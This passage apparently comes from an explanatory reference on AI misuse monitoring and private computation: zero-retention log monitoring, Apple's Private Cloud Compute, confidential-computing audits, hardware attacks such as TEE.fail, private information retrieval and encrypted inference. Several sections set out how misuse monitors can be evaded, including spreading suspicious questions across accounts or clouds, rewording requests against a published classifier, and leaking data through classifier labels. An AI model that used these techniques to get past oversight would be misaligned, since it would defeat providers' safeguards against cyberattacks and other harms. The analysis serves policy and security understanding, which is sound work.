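In the earlier calculation, fifteen suspicious questions raised the probability that a user was an attacker to about 77%. If the attacker spreads those questions evenly over three customers' accounts, each account shows only five, and the probability for each is about 0.3%. None of the three accounts would be likely to set off an alert.

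Both companies say they are concerned about this kind of attack. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that single-request checks can miss, and Anthropic says effective detection has to connect data "across time and accounts". Neither announcement makes clear whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. The monitoring software could in principle open three banks' logs and compare them, but each bank would have to allow its key to be used for a search that also covered its competitors' logs.

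A provider could instead compare data it already has, such as labels, timing and network addresses. That would help detect accounts that each look suspicious or that all connect from the same place. It would miss the fifteen questions in the example if the attacker also varied the connection, since five clues are too few to produce a label. An attacker who divided the work between Claude on Amazon's cloud and Claude on Google's would be even harder to track, because a different company runs the monitoring on each.

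### Who deals with the false alarms

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. If a firm sends 100,000 requests a day and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them, the firm would get ten false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than three hours to review. A large bank already has people for this, but a small law firm may not, and it might start closing alerts unread.

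Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company bills for the storage. Reviewing alerts probably costs much more. Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's system, saying that zero retention had moved the burden of investigation without removing it.

The provider loses the second review. In the example at the start of this reference, a detector raised 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and human reviewers cut the false alarms to about 100. Under PSP, those reviewers work for the customers. OpenAI has all 10,099 labels and learns which were wrong only if customers tell it. It could choose to act only on the most severe labels, or wait until a customer had several.

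Customers' own verdicts would not help much, because an innocent bank and a guilty one would both report a false alarm. OpenAI would need to see some of the text to tell them apart. If the bank chose what to send, it might pick its most innocent conversation, so OpenAI would do better to use its index to request particular records.

This kind of appeal may be useless to a defence ministry. If the flagged conversation is secret, the ministry must either disclose it to an American company or accept a restriction it thinks is a mistake. A trusted third party with the right security clearance could read the text and report only a verdict, but neither company offers this in its announcement.

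The software may also be slow to improve. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use EFS customers' data to train its models or classifiers. That protects confidentiality, but it means that a bank may have to keep clearing the same false alarm every week.

### Checking who the user is

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead checks who the user is. A provider that knows a user is a professional security tester can judge their question about a software weakness differently, without reading everything else they have asked.

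Suppose that only 1 verified tester in 100,000 is an attacker. Honest testers ask about weaknesses all day, so an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest tester to ask such a question, instead of twice as likely. After fifteen questions, the probability that a verified user is an attacker is about 0.015%, compared with 77% for an unknown user in the earlier example. Nearly all the false alarms about testers would disappear.

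By the same calculation, someone who stole a tester's account could ask the same fifteen questions and look just as innocent. Verification therefore makes it more important to monitor for stolen credentials. That monitoring depends on noticing unusual behaviour, so the provider's software still has to examine the logs.

Identity checks also reduce confidentiality. A defence ministry that enrolled its staff would give the provider a list of the people who do its most sensitive cyber work. It could ask the provider to verify the ministry as a whole, but then the provider would not know which employee was asking.

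Both companies already check organisations in this broader way. OpenAI has to approve a customer for ZDR. On the application form for *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), Anthropic asks for details to confirm eligibility and doesn't guarantee access. Such checks may keep out an obvious front company, but they are less useful when the approved customer resells access. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic would have learned nothing about the scientists by approving the platform they used. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to products that other companies build on Claude, so it will depend on those companies to know who their users are.

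## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and confidential computing

A bank that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's new monitoring systems can guard the stored logs, but it can't see what the provider's machines do with its text while the model is answering. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), an AI service running since 2024, lets outsiders check much of what its servers do with users' text. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, nobody except the user can read those requests, not even Apple employees with administrative access to the servers.

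PCC is an example of confidential computing, which means processing data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The server still has to decrypt the text before the model can use it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it does not yet scale to large language models, according to *PCC* (2024), an assessment of the design by the security firm Trail of Bits. Apple instead focused on limiting what the server can do with the text and who can get into the server.

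### What Apple required of the design

Apple set itself five requirements.

1. Stateless computation: the server uses the text only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, even for fixing faults.
2. Enforceable guarantees: the technology has to prevent a leak, so that privacy doesn't depend on staff following a policy.
3. No privileged access: staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
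4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running that same software.

Zero data retention (ZDR) resembles only the first of these, and it is a contractual promise. The other four concern whether anyone could break such a promise and whether outsiders would find out.

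To meet the third requirement, Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only records in formats that Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance can leave the server. Apple's engineers therefore have to diagnose faults without seeing the requests that caused them.

### The path of a request

Take a trade official whose iPhone sends a long email to PCC for a summary.

1. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer, which shares out the work, returns a small set that are likely to be free. The load balancer has no information about who is asking.
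2. The phone checks each server's certificate and a signed statement of the software it is running. It rejects any server whose software is missing from a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can open it.
4. The request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
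5. A single-use token shows that the request comes from a genuine user. Apple signs these tokens without seeing their final form, so it cannot later match a token to the person who obtained it.
6. One server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns an encrypted summary and deletes the text. It also discards its storage keys whenever it restarts, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

The small set of servers in the first step limits the damage if a hacker takes over one of them. If there are *N* servers and the phone encrypts each request for *k* of them, chosen evenly, one server can open at most *k*/*N* of all requests. With 10,000 servers and 20 per request, that is 0.2%. If someone sent 500 requests, there would still be a 63% chance that the hacker could open at least one. But the hacker could not choose whose requests those were, and would learn the sender's identity only if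 the text revealed it, as the official's email probably would.

### Remote attestation and the public log

The check in the second step is called remote attestation. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The hardware then signs a report with a private key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip. In general form,

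report = Sign(fingerprint, server's public key, random number).

The user's device checks the signature to confirm that the report came from genuine hardware. It then encrypts its request with the public key in the report, so that only that server can decrypt it. The device also supplies the random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Some early versions left out the random number.

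A user learns very little from a fingerprint alone, since malicious software has one too. Apple therefore publishes the fingerprint of every version in a log from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed. It also publishes the software so that researchers can look for flaws and check that it matches the fingerprints. Apple gives them some of the source code and a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and it pays rewards for reports of serious problems.

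Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a software version after logging it, so a phone may send requests to software that no outsider has inspected. If that software secretly copied requests, researchers could discover this later from evidence that Apple could not withdraw. The log mainly deters Apple from cheating, and gives less protection to someone who only needs to keep a secret for a month.

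The scheme also gives Apple considerable power, because it designs the chips, writes the software and makes the phones that do the checking. An outside observer monitors how Apple checks new servers before they enter service. The accountants Ernst & Young have also reported on this part of the system, and Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers its provisioning controls from May 2025 to April 2026. This is useful evidence that a rogue supplier or employee has not tampered with the servers, but weaker evidence that Apple itself has not decided to do so.

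### Moving onto Google's servers

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's newest models use technology from Google's Gemini, and the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use, now runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Google helped build both the models and the servers, but is not supposed to see users' requests.

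Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the same five requirements to different hardware: Intel processors, Nvidia AI chips and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple still has to approve all the software. Where a compromised part could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

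Moving to Google's data centres may make forgery harder. On its own servers, a dishonest Apple could in principle forge the whole chain of evidence, while on Google Cloud it should need another manufacturer's help. But the move also adds companies, parts and code in which something can go wrong.

The Intel and Nvidia hardware supports a general form of confidential computing that any cloud customer can use. A normal cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software) under a control program that can read everything in memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so the control program and the staff who run it can read only scrambled data.

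AI models mostly run on chips separate from the main processor, so the text has to pass safely between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can have its own protected memory and an encrypted connection to the processor. Alternatively, engineers can attach an ordinary AI chip so that only the protected virtual machine can reach it, but the data then travels unencrypted and some attacks remain possible.

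Large models create another gap because they are often spread over several AI chips. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the links between Nvidia chips of the H100's generation are not encrypted, and neither is the chips' memory. For protection, Meta relies partly on the speed of those links and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them, but a well-funded intelligence agency might build its own.

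This kind of hardware protects memory and signs reports. It doesn't determine what the software logs, how the service chooses a server, or whether outsiders can inspect the code. Apple had to design those parts itself, and other companies have made different choices.

### The Google, Meta and Anthropic designs

Google uses Private AI Compute for features on its phones, and Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp features such as summarising unread messages. Anthropic's paper with the security company Pattern Labs describes a reference design, not a product. Besides hiding customers' text, the design can hide the model's weights from the company that runs the servers.

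| | Apple | Google | Meta | Anthropic and Pattern Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Apple's chips, plus Intel, Nvidia and Titan on Google Cloud | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips | Various |
| Who checks the attestation | User's device | Mainly Google's internal systems | User's device | Customer's device or a key service |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published software and some source code | Published fingerprints, with more access for approved auditors | Software, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts | Source code, if the operator adopts the open-source option |
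| Misuse checks inside | None described | A filter on the model's answers | Classifiers whose results Meta cannot see | None described |

Google's design requires users to trust the company more than Apple's does. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports an audit by the security firm NCC Group, on which ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days. They found 11 problems, of which they rated three as medium risk and none higher. They concluded that the system protects users well against a malicious employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data, for example by authorising a modified server. The audit did not cover the AMD protection that several of Google's servers depend on.

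Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever designs an AI chip can add a hidden way to copy data out of it. The same must be true of Apple's chips. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised that future versions of the system would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's system is the most instructive because it found serious faults behind apparently valid attestations. The firm's record of the twelve-week review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them. In one, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings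 to add code that copied users' messages, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

In another fault, the reports did not include a random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one protected server once could have kept its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received messages from every user who connected to it. Meta fixed these two faults before launch. Of the 28 issues, it fixed 16 fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

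Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta had built the service, not from the idea of protected hardware, and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes. A separate review by NCC Group (2025) found no way around the limits on how Meta's source code uses messages. But it warned that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and Nvidia technologies that are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". Both reviews date from 2025, and Meta has since extended the system to private AI chats, as PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes.

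Some text also leaves Meta's protected area by design. When the model needs current information, it writes a web search and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, and does not attach the user's identity. A search that short can still contain "Company X pension deficit 2026" or the name of a takeover target. Users can switch the feature off, but if they leave it on, they see the searches only after they are sent.

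All three services are for consumers, but the AI company Cohere offers one for organisations, called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a design meant to protect prompts and answers even from the operator of the underlying machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. The slowdown from confidential computing is evidently acceptable for phone features used by very many people, whereas Anderson and colleagues say homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude away from being practical.

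### Could a misuse classifier run inside?

A classifier is an ordinary program, so it can run in the same protected memory as the model. Google already does something similar with protected servers called AI Safety Modules, which check each answer for policy violations and copyrighted material before the user receives it.

Meta also runs classifiers inside its confidential computing environment, but keeps itself from seeing their results. Its engineers disguise how much traffic the classifiers receive, in case an observer could infer the results from it. The files that the servers load include thresholds and a database for "integrity" checks. Meta doesn't explain what these checks look for, though technology companies often use "integrity" to refer to work against abuse.

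A classifier inside the protected area could therefore block a request for malware without telling anyone. To warn the provider too, the software would have to let out another kind of message, such as a category and severity. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reports only a category and severity to the company. Tetali calls the use of confidential computing for such safeguards an open area of exploration. None of the four designs in the table describes an alert to the provider.

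Apple's own privacy promise is part of the obstacle to monitoring PCC for misuse. Under Apple's first requirement, PCC may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and an alert about possible misuse would serve another purpose. To allow such alerts, Apple would have to change its promise, and researchers could see the change in the published software.

If a provider did add an alert, users would need to know what could set it off. Attestation proves which classifier is running but not that the classifier is harmless. A program that looks for bomb-making and one that looks for discussion of sanctions could both produce valid attestation reports, so a foreign ministry would have to inspect the classifier or trust someone else who had.

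Publishing the classifier would let the ministry do this, but would also help attackers. Someone planning a cyberattack could run their own copy and reword a request until it passed. The provider would see only the version that worked. Security engineers usually prefer systems that stay safe when everyone knows how they work. Encryption achieves this by keeping the key secret, but a classifier makes mistakes that anyone with a copy can search for.

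As a compromise, a provider could keep the classifier secret but publish the program that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this approach for the main model, with the weights arriving encrypted and staying hidden while anyone can inspect the program that loads and runs them. With a classifier delivered this way, the ministry could confirm that the program can release only a short label.

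A short label limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it. A dishonest classifier that could attach one of the earlier example's 32 labels, worth five bits each, to every request might smuggle out 5,000 bits over 1,000 requests, enough for about 600 characters of text. If the public program allowed only one alert per 1,000 requests, the most it could reveal would be

log₂(1,000 × 32) ≈ 15 bits.

That would be far too little for a document, but it could still reveal, for example, whether the ministry was discussing sanctions. The limit would also suppress a second genuine alert.

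The ministry would still have to trust the provider about what the hidden classifier looks for, though an independent examiner could test it in confidence. Meta offers some further protection by recording its private models' fingerprints in a log that Cloudflare runs. WhatsApp users can export a report with the fingerprints of the "integrity models" that handled their messages. So Meta could not quietly give one person a special classifier, although nobody outside the company can tell what the usual one detects.

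False alarms would be especially hard to resolve in a system that deletes everything. By the time anyone received an alert, the only remaining copy of the conversation would be on the user's device. A wrongly flagged user could supply it, but an attacker would delete it.

### Looking across requests

Apple does not describe any way of detecting misuse across requests in PCC, and the design would make it very difficult. The server keeps nothing after it answers, the token does not identify the user, and the relay hides the user's IP address. According to Anderson and colleagues, Google's system prevents the company from telling whether two requests came from the same person.

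The fifteen mildly suspicious questions from the earlier example would therefore appear to come from fifteen different people. The system could not combine weak clues or count repeated failures, because it would have no account to attach them to. The features that stop a spy from singling out one official's requests also prevent a safety team from doing the same with an attacker's.

A chat service that keeps no memory between messages, such as WhatsApp's, has to receive the earlier messages again with each new one. A classifier could therefore still examine the whole conversation, though an attacker could defeat it by starting a new conversation.

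The provider can also limit how often each device uses the service. This is difficult with ordinary anonymous tokens because the issuer cannot link a client's repeated requests for them. IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft from the internet's main standards body, proposes a way to add limits. Google uses a separate server to count requests for tokens without seeing the prompts. The filter in the earlier example stops 99.5% of attempts, so an attacker who made 500 at once would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A limit of 50 attempts a day would reduce the chance to about 22% a day, but the attacker could still make all 500 attempts in ten days.

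This loss matters more as the models improve. Criminals gain little from summarising emails anonymously, but Apple's new models can plan and use tools. Apple controls which features can use PCC, and this probably makes misuse harder than on a service that accepts requests from any program.

Confidential computing does not require a system to delete the data it processes, so an organisation could choose a design that keeps logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that releases a decryption key only to software with an approved fingerprint. A bank could use such a service to protect the logs that it keeps for OpenAI or Anthropic to search. It would inspect one version of the monitoring program and release its key only to that version. If the provider changed the program, the new version could not get the key until the bank approved it. The bank would know which software had read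 its logs, but updates would be slower.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these designs fail if someone can extract the secrets from the chips. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. It required physical access to the server and administrative control of its operating system, but the equipment cost less than $1,000. By observing encrypted data on its way to and from memory, the researchers recovered secret keys, including those Intel processors use for attestation.

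An attacker with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which depends on a trustworthy processor beside the chip. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

That reply is reasonable if the threat is a hacker or an engineer working remotely. It is much less reassuring if the threat is the operator, because a company that owns a data centre has physical access to its servers and administrative control of them. A government that can compel the company might obtain both. These are the parties a foreign ministry most wants to keep out.

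Providers can make a stolen key less useful by limiting which processors users trust. Otherwise, an attacker could buy a genuine processor, extract its key at home and use it to fool users. Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add controls over which processors to trust, and Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines. Apple's list of Google's machines serves the same purpose. Apple's rule about two manufacturers also means that a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to read users' data.

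Apple also plans for physical attacks on its servers. It photographs their components in high resolution during manufacture, fits a tamper switch, and checks the machines again when they arrive at the data center. An attacker might still break into one server, but would reach only a small, random share of requests.

### Courts and network watchers

The LessWrong essay argues that a subpoena cannot compel access to users' queries in these systems. That is probably right for past requests, since the provider has nothing to hand over. It is less certain for future requests, because a court might order the provider to change its software. On PCC, the changed software would need an entry in the public log before any phone would use it. The entry might look like a routine update until Apple published the software, up to 90 days later.

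A court could also try to find out who sent a request. Anderson and colleagues think the most likely route is an order requiring Google and the relay company to combine their records. They expect Google's plans for attestation to make even this detectable.

Someone who watches the network can still see the size and timing of messages, the information that Whisper Leak used. Google's system adds no padding, so the encrypted data reveals the length of each request and answer. If a phone automatically summarises every call, a watcher can also tell from the timing of messages when a call took place.

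An organisation would probably get less anonymity from these services than consumers do. Apple can serve a phone without knowing whose it is, but a company that sells AI to a ministry normally needs an account to bill, so it would hold much the same usage records as an ordinary provider.

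## Private information retrieval and the Tiptoe search engine

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt a request before the model can answer it, so its privacy depends on the hardware and software protecting the decrypted text. Private information retrieval (PIR) is a cryptographic method that can only do lookups, but it fetches a database entry without the server learning which one. The server never has the query in readable form, so a thief or a court that obtained all the server's data still couldn't read it.

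*Private Information Retrieval*, by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, introduced the problem in 1995 with the example of an investor who wants to look up a stock's value in a database without the operator learning which stock. The investor could download the whole database. Chor and colleagues proved that with a single server, and privacy that no amount of computing power can break, essentially no method works by sending much less data than that. They also found methods that send less data by using two servers.

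### Two servers and four bits

Suppose two servers, A and B, each hold the same four bits: 1, 0, 1, 1. A user wants the third.

1. The user tosses a coin for each position to decide whether it goes into a random set. Say the set is {1, 4}.
2. The user sends {1, 4} to server A. For server B, the user adds position 3 to the set, or would remove it if it were already there. B receives {1, 3, 4}.
3. Each server looks up the bits at the positions it received and replies with 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, or 0 if not. A has two 1s and replies 0. B has three and replies 1.
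4. The user combines the two replies by the same rule. Together they contain a single 1, so the third bit is 1. Positions 1 and 4 counted towards both replies and cancelled out.

Server A learns nothing about the user's choice of position 3 because the coin tosses did not depend on it. Server B's set does depend on the choice, but B cannot tell from the set which position the user chose. The table lists every way B could have received {1, 3, 4}.

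| Position the user wants | Set sent to A | Set sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
| 3 | {1, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {1, 3} | {1, 3, 4} |

Each set in the middle column comes up with probability 1/16, so B's message is equally likely whichever position the user wants. The general definition requires this of every server *s*, every message *q* and any two positions *i* and *j*:

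P(*s* receives *q* | user wants *i*) = P(*s* receives *q* | user wants *j*).

If A and B compare their sets, though, the only position that differs is the one the user wanted. The scheme therefore assumes that the servers do not collude. Chor and colleagues argue that collusion would be too risky for a server, much as fraud is for a bank. They also advise users who have more to lose than the servers do not to rely on this deterrent. A foreign ministry may well be such a user, especially if one court could order both companies to hand over their records.

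This basic scheme saves no communication, because the user sends each server one bit for every position in the database. A better version arranges the database as a cube, so the user can describe a set with short lists of coordinates. For a database of about a billion bits, this reduces the total communication to about 12,300 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes.

### One server that computes on encrypted data

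In 1997 Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed that PIR needs only one server if that server's computing power is limited. Their scheme is secure only if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and today's single-server schemes make similar assumptions. Many of them use linearly homomorphic encryption, which lets a server multiply encrypted numbers by ordinary ones and add up the results without decrypting anything.

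Kim (2026), in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators*, explains the idea with four records. To fetch the second, the client encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 0 separately and sends them. If the records are 5, 8, 2 and 7, the server computes

E(0) × 5 + E(1) × 8 + E(0) × 2 + E(0) × 7 = E(8),

where E(8) is an encrypted 8 that only the client can open. Every encryption includes fresh randomness, so the three zeros look different from each other and the server cannot pick out the 1.

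A popular way to do this is called learning with errors. The client keeps a secret list of numbers **s**. To encrypt a number *m*, it picks a random list **a** and a small random error *e*, and sends **a** together with

*c* = **a**·**s** + *e* + Δ*m* (mod *q*).

Here **a**·**s** means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, Δ is a large fixed number, and "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *q*. The client decrypts *c* by subtracting **a**·**s** and rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ, which removes the error. *c* looks random to anyone without **s**. Adding two encrypted numbers adds their messages and their errors, so the sum decrypts correctly as long as the total error stays small.

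The server has to include every record in the sum. If it skipped one, it would know that the client did not want that record. For a lookup in a 1 GB database, the server therefore has to process the whole gigabyte, unless it and the client have prepared in advance. *ZipPIR* (Akhavan Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares what several schemes need for a database of that size.

| Scheme | Client stores | Data sent in advance | Speed (database size ÷ answering time) |
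|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 128 MB | 128 MB | 10 GB per second |
| Piano | 66 MB | 1 GB | 126 GB per second |
| ZipPIR | A secret key | 400 bytes | 3 GB per second |

Piano is fast because the client goes through the entire database beforehand and keeps a digest of it. The server can then answer each query by reading only a small part of the database. SimplePIR's client has to fetch new preparatory data whenever the database changes. ZipPIR's client has to do neither, because the server uses its idle time to prepare for each client separately.

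A client that can receive the entire database could also store a copy. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, which introduces Apple's open-source library, says this is feasible only for small databases that rarely change. That limit applies to phones, but a bank can easily store terabytes. The bank's more likely problem is that the owner of a valuable database won't hand over a copy.

Such an owner might dislike ordinary PIR too, because it protects only the person asking. SimplePIR, for example, arranges the database as a grid and gives the client a whole column at a time. Chor and colleagues mention later schemes that stop clients from learning more than they asked for. A company that sells financial records one by one would need something similar.

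### Tiptoe's search of 360 million pages

PIR assumes the client knows which entry it wants, but someone searching the web usually doesn't know which page has the answer. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) presents a search engine that finds relevant pages while hiding the query from its servers.

1. In advance, the servers convert each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar pages into clusters of about 50,000. The client downloads the embedding model and a list of the clusters' centres, about 330 MiB in all.
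2. The client converts the query into an embedding on its own machine and picks the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. The client sends an encrypted list with the query's embedding in that cluster's place and zeros in every other cluster's place. The servers multiply this list by the embeddings of all the pages. The zeros cancel the other clusters, leaving encrypted scores for the chosen one.
4. The client decrypts the scores and uses PIR to fetch the web addresses of the best matches.

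On 45 rented servers, Tiptoe searched 360 million pages in 2.7 seconds. The search used 145 core-seconds (the work one processor core does in 145 seconds) and cost about a third of a cent. The client and servers exchanged 56.9 MiB, though they can exchange about three-quarters of that before the user types anything. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that Coeus, the best earlier system for private text search, would have needed more than 900,000 core-seconds and $4 per search.

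The computation for each Tiptoe search still grows in proportion to the number of pages. Searching 8 billion pages would take about 1,900 core-seconds and 140 MiB of communication between the client and the server.

Search quality suffered more than the headline figures suggest. Henzinger and colleagues tested Tiptoe on 3.2 million documents, using real Bing queries for which people had chosen the best answer. They report that Tiptoe ranked this answer at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading non-private search engine and 6.7 for tf-idf, a classic keyword method. Each of these figures is 1 divided by a mean score, rather than an ordinary average of positions. A search scores 1 divided by the position of the chosen answer, or 0 if the answer is missing from the top 100. Tiptoe's mean score was about 0.13, which gives 7.7.

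In about 65% of the searches, Tiptoe looked in the wrong cluster and did not return the chosen answer. Some of the pages it returned may still have been useful. It does best on general ideas such as "knee pain" and worst on exact strings such as addresses and uncommon names. A bank looking up an obscure company or one of its directors would find this frustrating.

Tiptoe also doesn't hide when or how often someone searches, which is the kind of record Bloomberg's reporters used. It doesn't protect what users do after the search either. If a debt official searches privately and then opens the best result, the owner of that website can see what they are reading, just as the SEC could see what EDGAR's readers were reading.

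For an organisation, the best alternative may be to download Tiptoe's entire index. The index for those 360 million pages takes up 48 GiB, which is too much for most phones but fits on an ordinary laptop. A ministry that downloaded it could search without contacting any server. It could also search every cluster, which should recover much of the lost quality, but it would have to keep downloading updates.

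### Faster systems and everyday use

Much of Tiptoe's overhead comes from hiding which cluster the client is searching. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared several private search methods on the same hardware. On 100,000 passages, a Tiptoe query took 190 times as long as an unprotected one. EMVP, a method that encrypts both the query and the documents but reveals the cluster, was only about four times slower than unprotected search. But a cluster contains documents on related subjects, so revealing it may give away the topic of the query.

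Apple's photo search accepts a weaker version of this leak in exchange for speed. When an iPhone tries to recognise a landmark in a photo, it encrypts the image's embedding but tells the server which cluster of the database to search. To disguise this, Apple has phones send fake queries alongside the real ones and routes them all through another company's relay, as in Private Cloud Compute. According to *Wally* (2024), the paper behind the system, the server gets only deliberately noisy totals of how many queries each cluster receives.

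*Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) compares this design with Tiptoe on 3.2 million documents, assuming 10,000 processor cores. Apple's design handles more than 25,000 queries a second with 0.56 MB of communication each, while Tiptoe handles 909 with about 17.4 MB each. But Apple's design relies on mixing many users' queries together. A search service for a few dozen ministries would have far fewer real queries to mix, and would probably need many more fake ones.

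Apple uses PIR for exact lookups. An iPhone can identify a caller, fetch the logo of a business that has sent an email, or check a web address against a list of adult sites, without Apple learning the number, business or address. Rishi and Mughees say Apple's features based on homomorphic encryption run on over a billion devices.

PIR has become much faster. Kim's system, AltoPIR, uses the matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. It combines many clients' queries so that one pass through the database serves them all. On a 1 GB database, 16 cores answered 2,013 queries a second, compared with 83 for the fastest earlier scheme that Kim tested on the same processor. A similar design on a graphics chip was about three to five times faster than AltoPIR, but only for databases that fit in the chip's memory.

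Private search has also become better at finding the right document. *Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links each document to its nearest neighbours, so a search can move from one cluster to another instead of staying in the first one it chose. Compared with Pacmann, an earlier system that also follows such links, Amora found more of the correct matches and cut communication during searches by 93% to 99%. But Wang and colleagues tested it on at most 10 million items, far fewer than Tiptoe's 360 million pages.

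Kim also used AltoPIR to fetch Wikipedia passages for a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When 64 questions arrived at once, private retrieval from 21 million passages took 1.0 second, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for earlier schemes. The model then read the closest passages and began its answer about a tenth of a second later. Because the model read the passages unencrypted, an organisation that wanted to keep its question entirely private would have to run the model on its own machines, even if it used PIR to fetch the documents.

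### Writing an answer under encryption

PIR can return only an entry that already exists. To answer questions with PIR, a provider would have to store a reply to everything anyone might ask. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to answer in advance.

The provider would instead have to run the model on encrypted text. This takes fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply encrypted numbers by each other but is much slower than linear homomorphic encryption. A PIR server does one round of multiplying and adding, while a language model has dozens of layers, and some of their steps are not simple sums or products.

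Choosing the next word is especially difficult. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that the usual methods compare the scores of many candidate tokens, and comparisons take a lot of computation in CKKS, the encryption scheme best suited to this work. The chosen token also stays encrypted, so the server can't directly look up its embedding, which the model needs before it can continue.

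In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3-8B, running under encryption on a graphics chip, takes just under 100 seconds to write each token. At that rate, a 300-token answer, or a few paragraphs, would take about eight hours. Without encryption, the same model can write dozens of tokens a second, which is thousands of times faster. Still, Cachemir ran 67 times as fast on ordinary processors as THOR, a system from 2025.

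The programs are at least becoming easier to try. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip using their system, Themis, which they describe as the first open-source software of its kind. Their input was 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, while a ministry might want to submit a 50-page brief. Llama-3-8B is also a small model from 2024, and running a leading model under encryption would take far more computing power. For now, protected hardware of the kind Apple uses is a much cheaper way to hide a conversation from the company that runs the model.

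### Misuse that the server cannot see

A PIR server cannot distinguish a harmless lookup from a dangerous one, but its operator decides what goes into the database. If the operator leaves out instructions for making a pathogen, nobody can fetch them, so the operator does not need to monitor who tries. This precaution is much less effective for a language model, which can generate text that nobody stored.

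A provider running a model on encrypted text could run a misuse classifier on it too. But the verdict would also be encrypted, only the customer would have the key, and a customer planning an attack would not share the decrypted verdict with the provider.

The operator can still control who uses the service. Apple's *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* describes a phone web filter whose server uses anonymous tokens, like those of Private Cloud Compute, to admit only authorised devices. This would keep out unauthorised users, but not an authorised user with bad intentions.

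In the same filter, the phone first tests each web address against a compact local list, which never misses a blocked address but sometimes flags a harmless one. If the local list flags an address, the phone uses PIR to check it against the full list on the server, which learns neither the address nor the result. If the address is on the full list, the phone refuses to load the page.

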